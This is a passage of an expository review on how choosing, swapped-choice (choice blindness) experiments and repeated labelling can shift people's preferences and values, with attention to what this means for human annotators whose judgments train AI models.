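Neither account explains why picking an "unpreferred" face had no effect. On either theory, someone who believes she has just rejected a face as less likeable should like it less. Nakamura and Kawabata suggest that judging what one dislikes may be a different mental process from judging what one likes, or that people find it unnatural to judge faces this way.

Lee and Holyoak favour a third explanation, in which most of the change comes before the choice. On their account, people start with only a rough idea of how much they like each snack. That is enough for an easy choice, but a hard one makes them think again, and their estimates move apart until one option is clearly ahead. If so, spreading should appear before people report a choice, and it should go with faster and more confident choices. Lee and Holyoak found both. They also found that people's final ratings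 predicted their choices better than their first ratings did. If preferences were fixed and ratings equally noisy each time, both sets would predict choices equally well.

More than one process is probably at work. Refinement can't explain the effects of blind choice, because people who haven't seen the options have nothing to think over, and dissonance and self-perception, as usually stated, can't explain spreading that comes before the choice. Which process dominates matters for preference learning. If annotators refine their views while comparing two responses, the label records a better-informed preference than they had before, and the change is mostly a benefit. If they adjust their liking afterwards to justify a click, an accidental or careless choice can become a preference that affects later labels.

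Some evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond preferences. Cho reviews recent experiments by Kim and Cho in which perceptual judgments also shifted towards people's earlier decisions, and proposes the broader term "choice-induced judgment change". If so, regret about a rejected option can't fully explain the effect, because a perceptual judgment involves no attractive option to give up. This fits what Nakamura and Kawabata suggest, that a choice affects later judgments of the same quality. Picking the rounder face did not make people like it more, but it might make them see it as rounder. By the same reasoning, an annotator who compares responses for politeness all day might come to judge politeness differently without caring any more or less about it.

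### The essay experiment and dissonance theory

Dissonance theory draws much of its support from the essay-writing experiment, which psychologists call induced compliance. The experimenter has people write against their own opinion, reminding some that they are free to refuse and simply instructing the others to do it. According to the theory, those who feel free to refuse change their opinions more because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

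*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Its design was based on a 1983 study that had 10 people per condition and reported a very large effect (d = 2.40). In nearly every laboratory, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees, believing that a committee would read them. A third group suggested other policies for a committee to look at. Most students had given their opinion on fees at least a week earlier. After exclusions, the main analysis included 3,822 students.

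| Essay | Reminded they could refuse | Opinion before (1 to 9) | Opinion after (1 to 9) | Felt conflicted (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For higher fees | Yes | 1.60 | 2.60 | 2.61 |
| For higher fees | No | 1.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Other policies | Yes | 1.62 | 2.14 | 1.89 |

Students who had the reminder felt freer to refuse, but it made no difference to their opinions. The gap between the two groups who argued for higher fees was d = −0.03, and the confidence interval (−0.10 to 0.04) rules out all but a very small effect. Arguing for higher fees did change opinions. Students who did so after the reminder ended up more favourable to them than students who wrote about other policies (d = 0.26).

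Some versions of dissonance theory can accommodate this. Festinger's original theory was about inconsistency, and later psychologists added the requirement that people feel free. Students who argued for higher fees also felt more conflicted, as the theory predicts. But among those who had the reminder, the more conflicted students favoured higher fees less afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that students changed their minds to relieve discomfort. They may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments.

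Two dissonance researchers, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, objected that the instructed students still felt moderately free, so these students may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues replied in *When Replication Fails* (2024). They pointed to nine earlier studies in which the instructed groups had felt even freer, but researchers had still taken the results as support for the theory. They also listed about a hundred earlier experiments, most with fewer than 25 people per condition. They agreed that their result does not disprove dissonance theory, since it concerns a single type of experiment.

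The study also doesn't directly test whether choosing between two options changes liking. The students' "choice" was only that they could refuse the task, and they didn't pick one thing over another. They also spent several minutes producing arguments, which people in free-choice experiments don't do. An annotator who has to write a justification for each label is somewhere between these students and the people in free-choice experiments.

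The replication weakens the case for dissonance as the explanation of free-choice results. It is also a reason for caution about pooled estimates. The meta-analysis that gave 0.61 for uncorrected free-choice studies gave 0.81 for induced compliance, but the replication, which was large enough to detect a small effect, found no effect of feeling free. The corrected free-choice studies are a better basis for an estimate because they deal with a known flaw. But they are small too, and a preregistered free-choice experiment on the scale of the essay replication would test the 0.40 better than further pooling.

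### From holidays to moral values

A person who rates Greece slightly higher after seeing a star above it probably still wants the same things from a holiday. A value shift would carry over to new cases, so that someone who chose a quiet island came to care more about quiet. Most of these experiments measured liking only for the items that people had chosen or rejected. The job-offer study came closer to testing for a value shift, because Simon and colleagues asked how much each feature mattered, but it had no comparison group that made no choice.

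Changes in how much someone likes single responses can also cancel out. If she chooses between near-equal options more or less at random, she will come to like some cautious responses more and some bold ones more, with no overall shift towards either. Her values could change only if her choices leaned one way, for instance because she was following guidelines to favour caution, and if the effect spread beyond the responses she had judged.

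Moral judgments could be either more or less open to change than judgments of faces. In dissonance theory, discomfort grows with the importance of what is at stake, so a hard moral choice should change people more than a choice of snack. But Sleegers and colleagues note that strong attitudes tend to last, and people often hold their moral views strongly. The free-choice experiments don't test this because they use items that people have only mild feelings about.

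Of the topics studied in this evidence, tuition fees come closest to a matter of principle. Students who wrote essays arguing for higher fees moved about half a point further on a nine-point scale than students who wrote about something else, but they remained firmly opposed. Vaidis and colleagues asked for their opinions right after the essay, so the half-point difference may be a shift in their answers that would have faded by the following week.

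## What happens when people are told they chose something else

In choice-blindness experiments, people make a real choice, and the experimenter then presents the option they rejected as the one they picked. Failing to notice the swap is called choice blindness. If people later prefer the option they had rejected, their original preference can't be the reason. In a blind choice, by contrast, people never see the options, so nothing the experimenter tells them can contradict their decision.

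### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The participant pointed at one, and the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, the participant then picked up the photograph and explained the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph, and used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected face.

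Two people saw how the trick worked. The other 118 went through 354 swaps and objected on the spot to 46 of them, or 13 percent. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, described the trick, and let people pick out any faces they suspected. Even counting these later reports, people had noticed at most 26 percent of the swaps. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different. Among those who had noticed nothing, 84 percent said they would have spotted such a swap.

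People explained the swapped faces as readily as the ones they had chosen. Independent raters judged the two sets of explanations equally emotional, specific and confident. Some people cited features that only the face they hadn't chosen had. Others described the face they had originally picked. For example, one person praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

### Why chance has to decide who gets a swap

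Choice-blindness experiments avoid the flaw in the free-choice design because chance, not the person's preference, determines whether she receives the face she picked or the other one. Her tastes and errors should be the same, on average, with or without a swap. If the swap has no effect, she should pick her original face again equally often in both cases.

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) used the card trick to test this. Forty people chose one face from each of 15 pairs, and for six of the pairs they also explained their choice and rated both faces. The experimenter swapped the faces in three of these six pairs. Everyone then chose from all the pairs again, without swaps, and rated each face on its own from 1 to 10. People noticed about a third of the 120 swaps, counting every kind of detection.

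| | No swap | All swaps | Noticed swaps | Unnoticed swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the original face again | 93.3% | 56.6% | 82.5% | 43.8% |
| Final rating of the original face minus the rejected one | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns, which Johansson and colleagues used for their main analysis. It shows a drop of 37 percentage points in how often people stood by their choice. This probably understates the effect on someone who is fooled, because it includes swaps that people noticed. The last column shows the most striking change, but comparing it with the first introduces a selection problem similar to the one in Brehm's method. Someone who barely preferred one face is probably less likely to notice a swap, and also more likely to switch without one, so keeping only the unnoticed swaps probably favors trials where the preference was weak.

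Johansson and colleagues also answered Chen and Risen's criticism more directly. The experimenter swapped half of the six pairs at random, so people were equally likely to receive the left face or the right one, regardless of which they had chosen. The researchers could therefore ignore the original choices and compare people who had received the left face with people who had received the right one. Each group later favoured the face it had received, and the difference in final ratings was d = 0.73.

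That figure isn't comparable to the much smaller pooled 0.40 from corrected free-choice experiments, because Johansson and colleagues calculated theirs across 240 trials as if each had come from a different person, although every participant contributed six. This also makes their results look more certain than they are, though it is unlikely to explain a 37-point gap.

People might also have come to like the rejected face because they looked at it for longer. In a second experiment, 20 people went through the swap procedure without the ratings, and 20 others held one of the faces for ten seconds, knowing whether they had chosen it. People who held a face they had rejected picked their first choice again 78 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent after a swap. The difference was only just statistically significant, so extra viewing may explain some of the change but probably not all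 of it.

### Two weeks later

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found another possible flaw. Right after people explained each choice, Johansson and colleagues had them rate the face they had supposedly chosen, then the other one. Anyone who took the order as a hint, or just rated the first face higher, would seem to have changed preference, and could have repeated those ratings later.

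Taya and colleagues ran the task on a computer with 32 people in Singapore and moved all the ratings to a separate stage about six minutes later. Each person saw 20 pairs of faces. They only chose a face for ten pairs, typed reasons for their real choice for five, and typed reasons for choosing the face they had rejected for the other five. People objected to 17 percent of the 160 swaps at the time. About two weeks later, 25 of them rated the faces again online. The table shows how much higher they rated the face they had really chosen, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

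| | After about 6 minutes | After about 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chose only | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

After six minutes, the swap had weakened people's preference for their original choice but had not reversed it. By the second rating, the three conditions were about the same. With 25 people, the study could have missed a small lasting effect, but there was no sign of one in the results.

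The first two rows are more relevant to annotation than the third, because they involve no deception. Taya and colleagues assigned face pairs to the conditions at random, so false spreading should be about equal in both. The difference suggests that explaining a real choice strengthened people's preference for the chosen face, at least for a few minutes. People also saw that face again while they explained, although Taya and colleagues found no relation between viewing time and the ratings. An annotator who has to write a reason for each label may come to favour the chosen response a little more.

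### Political attitudes

A preference between two strangers' faces is easy to change because little depends on it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tried the same deception on opinions that people had some reason to defend. They tested 140 people at Lund University in Sweden, then repeated the experiment with 232.

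Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 statements on current issues, such as whether the state should take back control of schools from local councils. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of these across the midpoint of the scale, so that someone who had agreed now appeared to disagree. Participants read out each statement and said where they stood, and half of them also explained why. Everyone could correct an answer by pressing a "change" button. Participants rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week, and learned of the deception only after that.

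People accepted 52 percent of the false answers in the first experiment and 50 percent in the second. Most of what Strandberg and colleagues report about attitude change concerns these accepted answers. On a scale 100 millimetres long, their combined estimates for how far attitudes had moved towards the false answer were roughly:

| Accepted false answers | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
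| Only stated the position | 20 mm | 10 mm |
| Also explained it | 30 mm | 20 mm |

After a week, 41 to 47 percent of the accepted answers were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original answer. For answers the tablet had not altered, the figure was 12 to 17 percent.

These numbers have the same weakness as those from the unnoticed face swaps, because people decided which false answers to accept. Strandberg and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones. In that comparison, the alteration moved attitudes by about 12 or 13 mm after a few minutes. After a week, the effect was about 5 mm in the first experiment and 7 mm in the second. If the false answers that people corrected had no effect, the whole effect came from the half they accepted. The one-week shift for accepted answers would then be about 9 mm and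 15 mm, a little below the direct estimates. Selection therefore seems to inflate these estimates somewhat, but not to account for the whole effect.

The comparison between stating and explaining is harder to interpret, because people who had to explain their answers corrected about 10 percentage points more of the false ones, so the answers they accepted were a more selected group. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 mm to the shift in each experiment, and neither difference was statistically significant. Asking for reasons seems to have made people catch more of the errors but move further towards the ones they missed. How long they spent talking about an accepted answer made no measurable difference.

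This study meets two of the three tests for a value shift, because the change lasted a week and chance determined which answers the tablet altered. It doesn't meet the third, since people answered the same statements each time. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that participants were reconciling two memories, one of their original answer and one of the answer on the tablet. In the short term, attitudes moved about half the distance between the two answers, which fits this idea. If it is right, the later answer is partly a report of what the person thinks she said before, and her reasons for her view on schools may not have changed. Strandberg and colleagues say little is known about whether false feedback about people's values would change how they behave.

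### Noticing without saying so

People who stay silent may still have noticed. They might not want to accuse the experimenter of a mistake, or might think they pressed the wrong key. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether silent people had noticed by measuring their pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in the second, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces. A computer swapped eight of each person's choices.

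Participants reported between 56 and 60 percent of the swaps as they happened. Their pupils also widened at swaps they didn't mention. After learning about the deception, they looked through all the pairs for ones the computer had swapped, and correctly marked 135 of the 206 swaps (66 percent) they had let pass. Nine of the ten people in the photograph experiment who hadn't mentioned any swap explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

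The 66 percent figure depends heavily on what people were looking at. They later picked out 83 percent of the unreported swaps of photographs but only 29 percent of the unreported swaps of faces, which are harder to remember. Recognising a swap later doesn't prove that someone noticed it at the time. But the memory test may also have missed some detections, because people's pupils widened even at swaps of faces that they neither reported nor picked out later.

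In 2013, Johansson and colleagues argued that their participants were not pretending in order to please the experimenter. They pointed out that preferences changed much less after noticed swaps. But a person who noticed and politely played along would have counted as not noticing, so this difference doesn't rule out pretending. They also cited eye-tracking data, unpublished at the time, in which pupils widened only at swaps that people reported. Grassi and colleagues found otherwise, and describe another study in which pupils also widened at unreported swaps.

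If some people noticed a swap without saying so, the effect on later choices still holds, because chance determined which trials included a swap, but its cause is less clear. Some people may have looked at the other option and decided it was just as good, which would be a real change of mind. Others may have kept their answers consistent to avoid an awkward conversation, which would be only an answer shift. Politeness explains the political results less easily, since people gave their final answers on paper a week later. But those who had knowingly let a false answer stand could have remembered it and stuck to it.

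A related objection is that people accept swaps because they had little preference in the first place. Some of Grassi and colleagues' participants described their choices as a coin toss. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, people had been less confident of the answers they let stand than of those they corrected. On a 100-point scale, their average confidence was 56 against 70 in the first experiment and 58 against 77 in the second.

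Weak preferences can't be the whole explanation. When the tablet hadn't changed an answer, people gave almost the same one a week later, which people without an opinion would not do. People's confidence also didn't predict how far their attitudes moved. The stability in the face experiment is weaker evidence, because people repeated 93 percent of their unaltered choices after they had just explained those choices and rated the faces. In the version without ratings, the figure was 83 percent.

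### Annotators and the wrong response

Wu (2026) applied the procedure to preference learning in *Aligning to Illusions*. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each person compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset and picked the better one in each pair. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed a single response, and participants had to justify their choice in writing. Four of these pages per person, 200 in all, showed the response the person had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The other response was no longer visible, and neither had a label such as A or B.

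Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went undetected, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 86 to 94 percent. Thirty-nine of the 50 annotators objected to none. Two language models coded the justifications separately and agreed on every one. They counted a swap as detected only if the annotator wrote that the response on the page was not the one she had selected, and not if she only criticised the response.

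A further group of language models judged which response each justification drew on, and Wu reports that people then checked the classifications:

| What the justification drew on | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator said that it was the wrong response | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response the annotator had really picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither in particular, as in "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

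Some annotators clearly adopted the swapped response. One had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which connected the name with the planet Venus. The page then showed a response that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

But this happened in only about a fifth of the swaps, and annotators more often described the response they had originally picked. They may have noticed the swap and ignored it, or written from memory without rereading the page. In a final questionnaire, nine people who had never objected described the manipulation, and Wu counts 40 percent of the participants as at least partly aware of it. "Undetected" here means only that nobody complained, not that 91 percent of annotators believed they had picked the other response.

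Wu argues that it doesn't matter to a developer whether an annotator misses an error or notices it and says nothing, because both leave the same bad label. This is true if the stored label is wrong. In the experiment, however, annotators had already clicked, and the swap affected only the next page, so a developer who saved the click would still have the right label. The experiment tested whether annotators can be relied on to catch a mistake in the record when they see it, and mostly they didn't.

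Wu did not have annotators compare or rate the same responses again, so the experiment can't show whether they came to prefer the swapped ones. Wu's claim that choice blindness changes preferences relies on earlier work on faces and political attitudes. Showing the annotators the same pairs a week later, along with some new ones, would have tested whether it also changes preferences in annotation.

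### Why the rates differ

Detection rates for changed moral attitudes fall between those for faces and politics. Wu reports that in a 2012 survey by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, people noticed at the time between a third and a half of the reversals of their moral opinions.

| What people judged | Study | Swaps not reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar AI responses | Wu | 91% |
| Faces, card trick | Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | 87% |
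| Faces, on a computer | Taya and colleagues | 83% |
| Moral attitudes | Hall and colleagues, 2012 | 50 to 67% |
| Political attitudes | Strandberg and colleagues | 50% |
| Colour photographs | Grassi and colleagues | 44% |
| Faces, on a computer | Grassi and colleagues | 40% |

The procedure matters at least as much as the subject, since detection rates in two studies of faces on a computer differ by more than 40 points. Strandberg and colleagues gave people a button for correcting answers and had them read their position aloud to an experimenter. Wu's annotators had only a text box for explaining why the response was better. Grassi and colleagues swapped eight choices per person, and people reported more swaps as the experiment went on. The images matter too. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34 percent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 percent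 between sad ones. People may also guard their moral and political views more closely than their opinions of a chatbot's answers, and the confidence ratings in the political study partly support this.

### When annotation resembles the experiment

In ordinary annotation, people click and move on to the next pair, so they are seldom told what they chose. Wu acknowledges this, and adds that professional platforms often keep both responses on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot. The experiments are more relevant when an annotator returns to a label. For example, a software fault might reverse the two responses on a review page, or an auditor might ask her to defend a label that a colleague had overwritten. She is in much the same position as Wu's participants if the page presents the label as hers, but if she knows it is someone else's, she is closer to the students who wrote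 essays in favour of higher tuition fees.

An interface can also lead people to reject a choice they did make. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people chose faces by moving a cursor. They confidently rejected the face they had wanted if they reached it through the wrong movement, and this changed their later preferences. If a page rearranged the responses after a click, an annotator might reject their own correct label.

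The most common case may not involve a software fault, because people can also come to prefer an option they picked by accident, as Johansson and colleagues point out. If annotators answer at random 10 percent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, about 50 of every 1,000 clicks go to the response the annotator likes less. A page that then asked her to justify the click would correctly show what she selected, even though she preferred the other response. Nobody has measured how often annotators come to prefer responses they selected by mistake. Random slips should largely cancel out, but the effects could add up if a reviewer kept replacing bold answers with cautious ones and asked the original annotators to explain the cautious ones.

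## How repeated annotation can change the annotator

The experiments on choosing and on swapped choices mostly study one decision about one pair of items. An annotator makes hundreds or thousands of decisions. She is paid, follows guidelines, and knows that a company will train a model on her decisions. Repetition could change her in at least four ways.

An annotator may form a habit. After a week of choosing the cautious response, she may choose it without much thought, even when the reason for it no longer applies. Habits depend on their setting, so this one should weaken when the task looks different. Her criteria may also sharpen or shift, so that a reply she would have called polite on Monday seems curt on Friday, even though she cares no more about politeness than before. Expressing the same attitude many times may strengthen it, and this is the most likely way for annotation to change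 her values. Fatigue or distress may also alter her judgments, but rest should reverse those changes.

### People who know they are training an AI

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the experiments closest to annotation, five studies from Washington University in St. Louis that used the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down low offers as unfair.

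*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, describes the procedure in detail. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from other people. A randomly chosen group was told that their responses would train an AI. They saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round, but were not told how the AI would learn. In the first experiment, which had 213 participants after exclusions, this group expected to play against the trained AI in a later session. The second experiment added a group training an AI that other people would face.

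People who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $1 to $3. The paper plots the acceptance rates without listing them, but its test statistics correspond to roughly these differences from the control group:

| Who would face the trained AI | Experiment | Fall in acceptance of unfair offers (d) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 1 | 0.36 |
| The participant | 2 | 0.62 |
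| Other people | 2 | 0.69 |

An effect size of d = 0.62 means that a randomly picked trainer would accept fewer unfair offers than a randomly picked control participant about two times in three. The second experiment also showed a smaller drop in acceptance of fair offers, apparently because trainers turned down more offers of $4. It made no difference whether an offer came from an AI or a person.

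Rejecting an unfair offer cost participants very little money in this game. The experimenters drew one round at random and paid 5 percent of what the participant had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was drawn and nothing otherwise, which averages less than a cent. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake, since earlier research found that they accept more unfair offers when the sums are larger.

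The effect lasted beyond the original session, which took about five minutes. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that participants came back two or three days later and played as they had the first time, even though they were told explicitly that they were no longer training an AI.

### Teaching, habit or values

The simplest explanation is that people wanted a fair AI, so they gave it examples of someone refusing unfair treatment. Self-interest could explain this only if the trainers expected to meet the AI again, but people training it for others rejected unfair offers just as often. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, reports much the same result from another version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI. The effect also remained when the researchers removed the webcam icon, in case people were playing fair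 because they felt watched.

Teaching can't easily explain the second session, though, because participants were no longer training an AI. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become habitual, and Ho told Communications of the ACM the same in *Role Reversals*: "The shift was habitual." The researchers had not asked participants why they changed their behaviour in the first place, and Kool suggested in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the experiment might just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

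A follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), tried to separate impulse from calculation. The AI was learning to respond to offers and would later face proposals from the participant or from other people. This reversed the incentive, because a participant who taught the AI to accept bad offers could keep the money now and make stingy proposals to it later. In three experiments, people rejected the unfair offers anyway, which Treiman and colleagues interpreted as intuition overriding deliberation.

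That reading leaves out the possibility that someone could think carefully, decide that an AI should not put up with unfair treatment, and reject the offer on principle. The result is evidence against calculated self-interest, but it doesn't show whether people rejected offers on impulse or to teach the AI a principle they had thought through.

"Habit" may also be too strong a word for what happened between the sessions. Psychologists usually use it for a response that a familiar setting triggers automatically after a lot of practice, but these participants had seen only about a dozen unfair offers. They may instead have settled on a rule in the first session, such as refusing anything below $4, and remembered it. In the job-offer experiments by Simon and colleagues, many changed ratings drifted back within a week. A remembered rule would last longer than a changed rating because it is easier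 to recall.

The result also doesn't establish a value shift. The study meets two of the three requirements, because people were randomly assigned to train the AI or not, and the change outlasted the session. But they played the same game both times. A habit or a remembered rule would affect how they played that game and perhaps little else, whereas someone who had come to care more about fairness should also behave differently when dividing chores or judging a stranger's pay.

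Another experiment with the same game suggests that learning someone else's standard can affect one's own choices. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, participants responded to offers ranging from 90:10 in the proposer's favour to 10:90 in their own. They then learned another person's preferences about such offers and responded for themselves again. They picked up an aversion to unequal splits, including splits that favoured them. Each offer in both rounds supposedly came from a different stranger, so a grudge against one proposer could not explain the change.

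This resembles annotation, because OpenAI's contractors also had to work out what somebody else wanted and choose accordingly. The face experiments by Nakamura and Kawabata gave some reason to hope that judging by an outside standard doesn't change one's own taste. The bargaining result suggests that it does, at least over the length of an experiment and for a standard that people may already partly accept.

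Developers face an immediate difficulty because annotators always know they are training an AI. Their answers may therefore describe how they think an AI should behave rather than how they behave themselves. This can be an advantage, since an annotator who is short with her colleagues may still want a chatbot to be patient. In the Government Technology article, a reprint from the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, Treiman gives an example where it would do harm. People teaching a self-driving car might drive with unusual care, leaving the car badly prepared for a city where drivers often run yellow lights.

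Telling people about the training can also change who takes part. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) point out that people who consent to having their behaviour used may differ systematically from those who refuse. Annotators have all consented, so comparing them with the general public would mix the effects of the work with the reasons they took it.

### Standards that move during grading

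People who grade AI outputs often discover what they want by grading. Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift in their 2024 paper *Who Validates the Validators?* They had built a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs, and watched nine practitioners use it. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs but couldn't settle on them until they had seen some outputs. Some added a criterion when they saw a kind of failure they had not imagined. Others reinterpreted an existing criterion to fit what the model tended to produce.

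Adding a criterion is mostly a gain. An annotator who has never seen a chatbot invent a legal case has no reason to check for it, and once she has seen it happen, she can better apply the standards she already held. Changing a criterion to fit the model is more troubling, because the standard for judging the model then depends partly on the model itself. The study had nine participants and gave no count of how many grades changed, so it shows that drift happens but not how much to expect.

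The mix of examples people judge can also shift the standard they apply. David Levari and colleagues showed this in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), where people judged a long series of dots as blue or not blue. As the experimenters made blue dots rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, when unethical research proposals became rare, people started rejecting ambiguous ones that they would otherwise have approved. Neither warning people that the mix would change nor paying them to stay consistent prevented the effect.

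Annotators face a similar change whenever a model improves. Suppose a tenth of its responses are rude in the first month and almost none are by the sixth. An annotator who marks responses as rude or acceptable may begin to mark brusque ones as rude, which would make the recorded improvement smaller than the real one. Direct comparisons are less affected because she can still tell which of two responses is ruder after her threshold has moved. But if politeness stops varying much, she may pay more attention to length or confidence, and her choices will change without any change in her convictions.

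In both cases, she may care about the same things as before. If she saw the first month's responses again, in their original proportions, her old threshold might well return.

### Being asked again and again

Survey researchers have long worried that taking part in earlier rounds of a survey can change people's later answers or behaviour, an effect called panel conditioning. It is useful evidence here because survey interviewers ask people for judgments without trying to persuade them.

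Some of the best studies randomised who was interviewed and then checked what people did. In 2011 Alix Peterson Zwane and colleagues reported five such field experiments. In the three about health, answering survey questions made households more likely to treat their drinking water or take up medical insurance. In the two about small loans, it had no detectable effect on borrowing. A question about diarrhoea may remind people that they meant to treat their water, while a question about household finances doesn't remind them of a similar intention.

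Asking people about their intentions can change what they do, but the size of the effect varies between studies. Before the 1984 US presidential election, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues asked some students whether they expected to vote. About 87 percent of those students voted, compared with 62 percent of students they had not asked. The groups were small, and when Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated the test with a much larger sample in 2000, asking made no difference. Chantelle Wood and colleagues later pooled 116 published tests of the effect and found an average of d = 0.24. A review of health behaviour by Angela Rodrigues and colleagues found an average of 0.09.

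These studies measured actions, and people can act on a reminder without changing what they value. Researchers studying attitudes have more often compared people new to a survey with people who have answered it before. Andrew Halpern-Manners and colleagues did so with the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, and found that earlier participation had shifted answers to at least some of its questions. Patrick Sturgis and colleagues proposed that a first interview makes people think about subjects they had neglected, so they have firmer views by the next one. Their study of a British panel found that answers became more consistent over successive rounds.

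If annotation works the same way, it would tend to turn non-attitudes into attitudes. An annotator with no view on whether chatbots should give blunt advice may have one after judging two hundred examples. Her labels would then look more reliable, and she would score higher on the kind of consistency check that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, even though the task itself had produced her opinion. Even if the new opinion is a good one, she formed it through an experience that the chatbot's users will not have had.

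Researchers have studied this process more directly by having people express the same attitude repeatedly. Martha Powell and Russell Fazio had people mark their position on an issue up to six times in slightly different ways. The more often they had done so, the faster they could later report it. Rob Holland and colleagues found that repetition also made people more certain of their attitudes. In 1992 James Downing, Charles Judd and Markus Brauer reported that it made attitudes more extreme.

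The evidence on speed applies most directly to annotation, since practice makes almost any judgment quicker. An annotator can become faster or more confident without changing her view, but this still affects the reward model because an annotator who hesitates less will choose more consistently. If she used to pick the cautious response 60 percent of the time and now picks it 80 percent of the time, the fitted difference in reward grows from 0.41 to 1.39. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same result whether she cares more about caution or has just become surer of the view she had.

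Expressing an attitude may not change it much by itself. In the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, having people explain an altered political answer added little or nothing to the change in their attitudes. Annotators also usually click on a response rather than state an attitude, and their reasons change from one pair to the next. Repeated expression should have more effect when guidelines require annotators to write the same justification hundreds of times, such as "this response is unsafe because it gives medical advice."

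### Fatigue and distress

Some annotators spend their days reading descriptions of abuse or violence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the sustained stress of this work could change which responses annotators reward. They present this as a hypothesis and include a plan for testing it.

A rater's state here means her current mood, attention and ability to regulate her emotions. The concern is that a systematic, sustained change in that state affects her labels. For instance, an exhausted annotator might favour responses that comfort the user immediately over responses that ask a useful question first. Annotators under the same strain may also agree with one another, so a company that checks quality by measuring agreement would not detect the problem.

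Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways psychological strain could affect workers who rank chatbot responses. Workers may move between labelling harmful content and ranking responses, often for the same contractor, and carry the strain from one job to the other. Or the responses they rank may be distressing. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is less direct evidence about preference ranking. So the harm to workers is better documented than any effect on how they rank responses.

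The paper makes five testable predictions and sets thresholds for the size of effect an initial audit should look for. Testing some of these predictions requires data that only companies hold. Preference datasets often include timestamps, but they seldom record what an annotator saw earlier that day, how long she had worked or whether she had taken a break. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore also propose auditing publicly available models for a writing style they call "survival level emotional authenticity", which they would measure through features of wording, structure and safety. They say this measure has not yet been shown to be reliable or valid.

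Even a reliable measure of that style would not show what caused it. A model might validate people's feelings quickly and intensely because its annotators were under strain, because they liked warmth even when rested, or because its developers asked for it. An experiment on annotators would be a stronger test. A company could randomly assign them to label either distressing or neutral material in the morning, then give everyone the same comparisons in the afternoon. If the groups chose differently, their state would have affected the labels. Repeating the comparisons after a week's rest would show whether the difference was an answer shift or something more lasting.

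### The missing before-and-after study

No published study appears to have measured annotators' values before and after a period of preference labelling and compared them with a randomly assigned control group that did no labelling. Treiman and colleagues come closest, but their study covered only one short session, a gap of a few days and a single game. Nobody appears to have measured how far annotators' criteria drift over weeks of labelling either.

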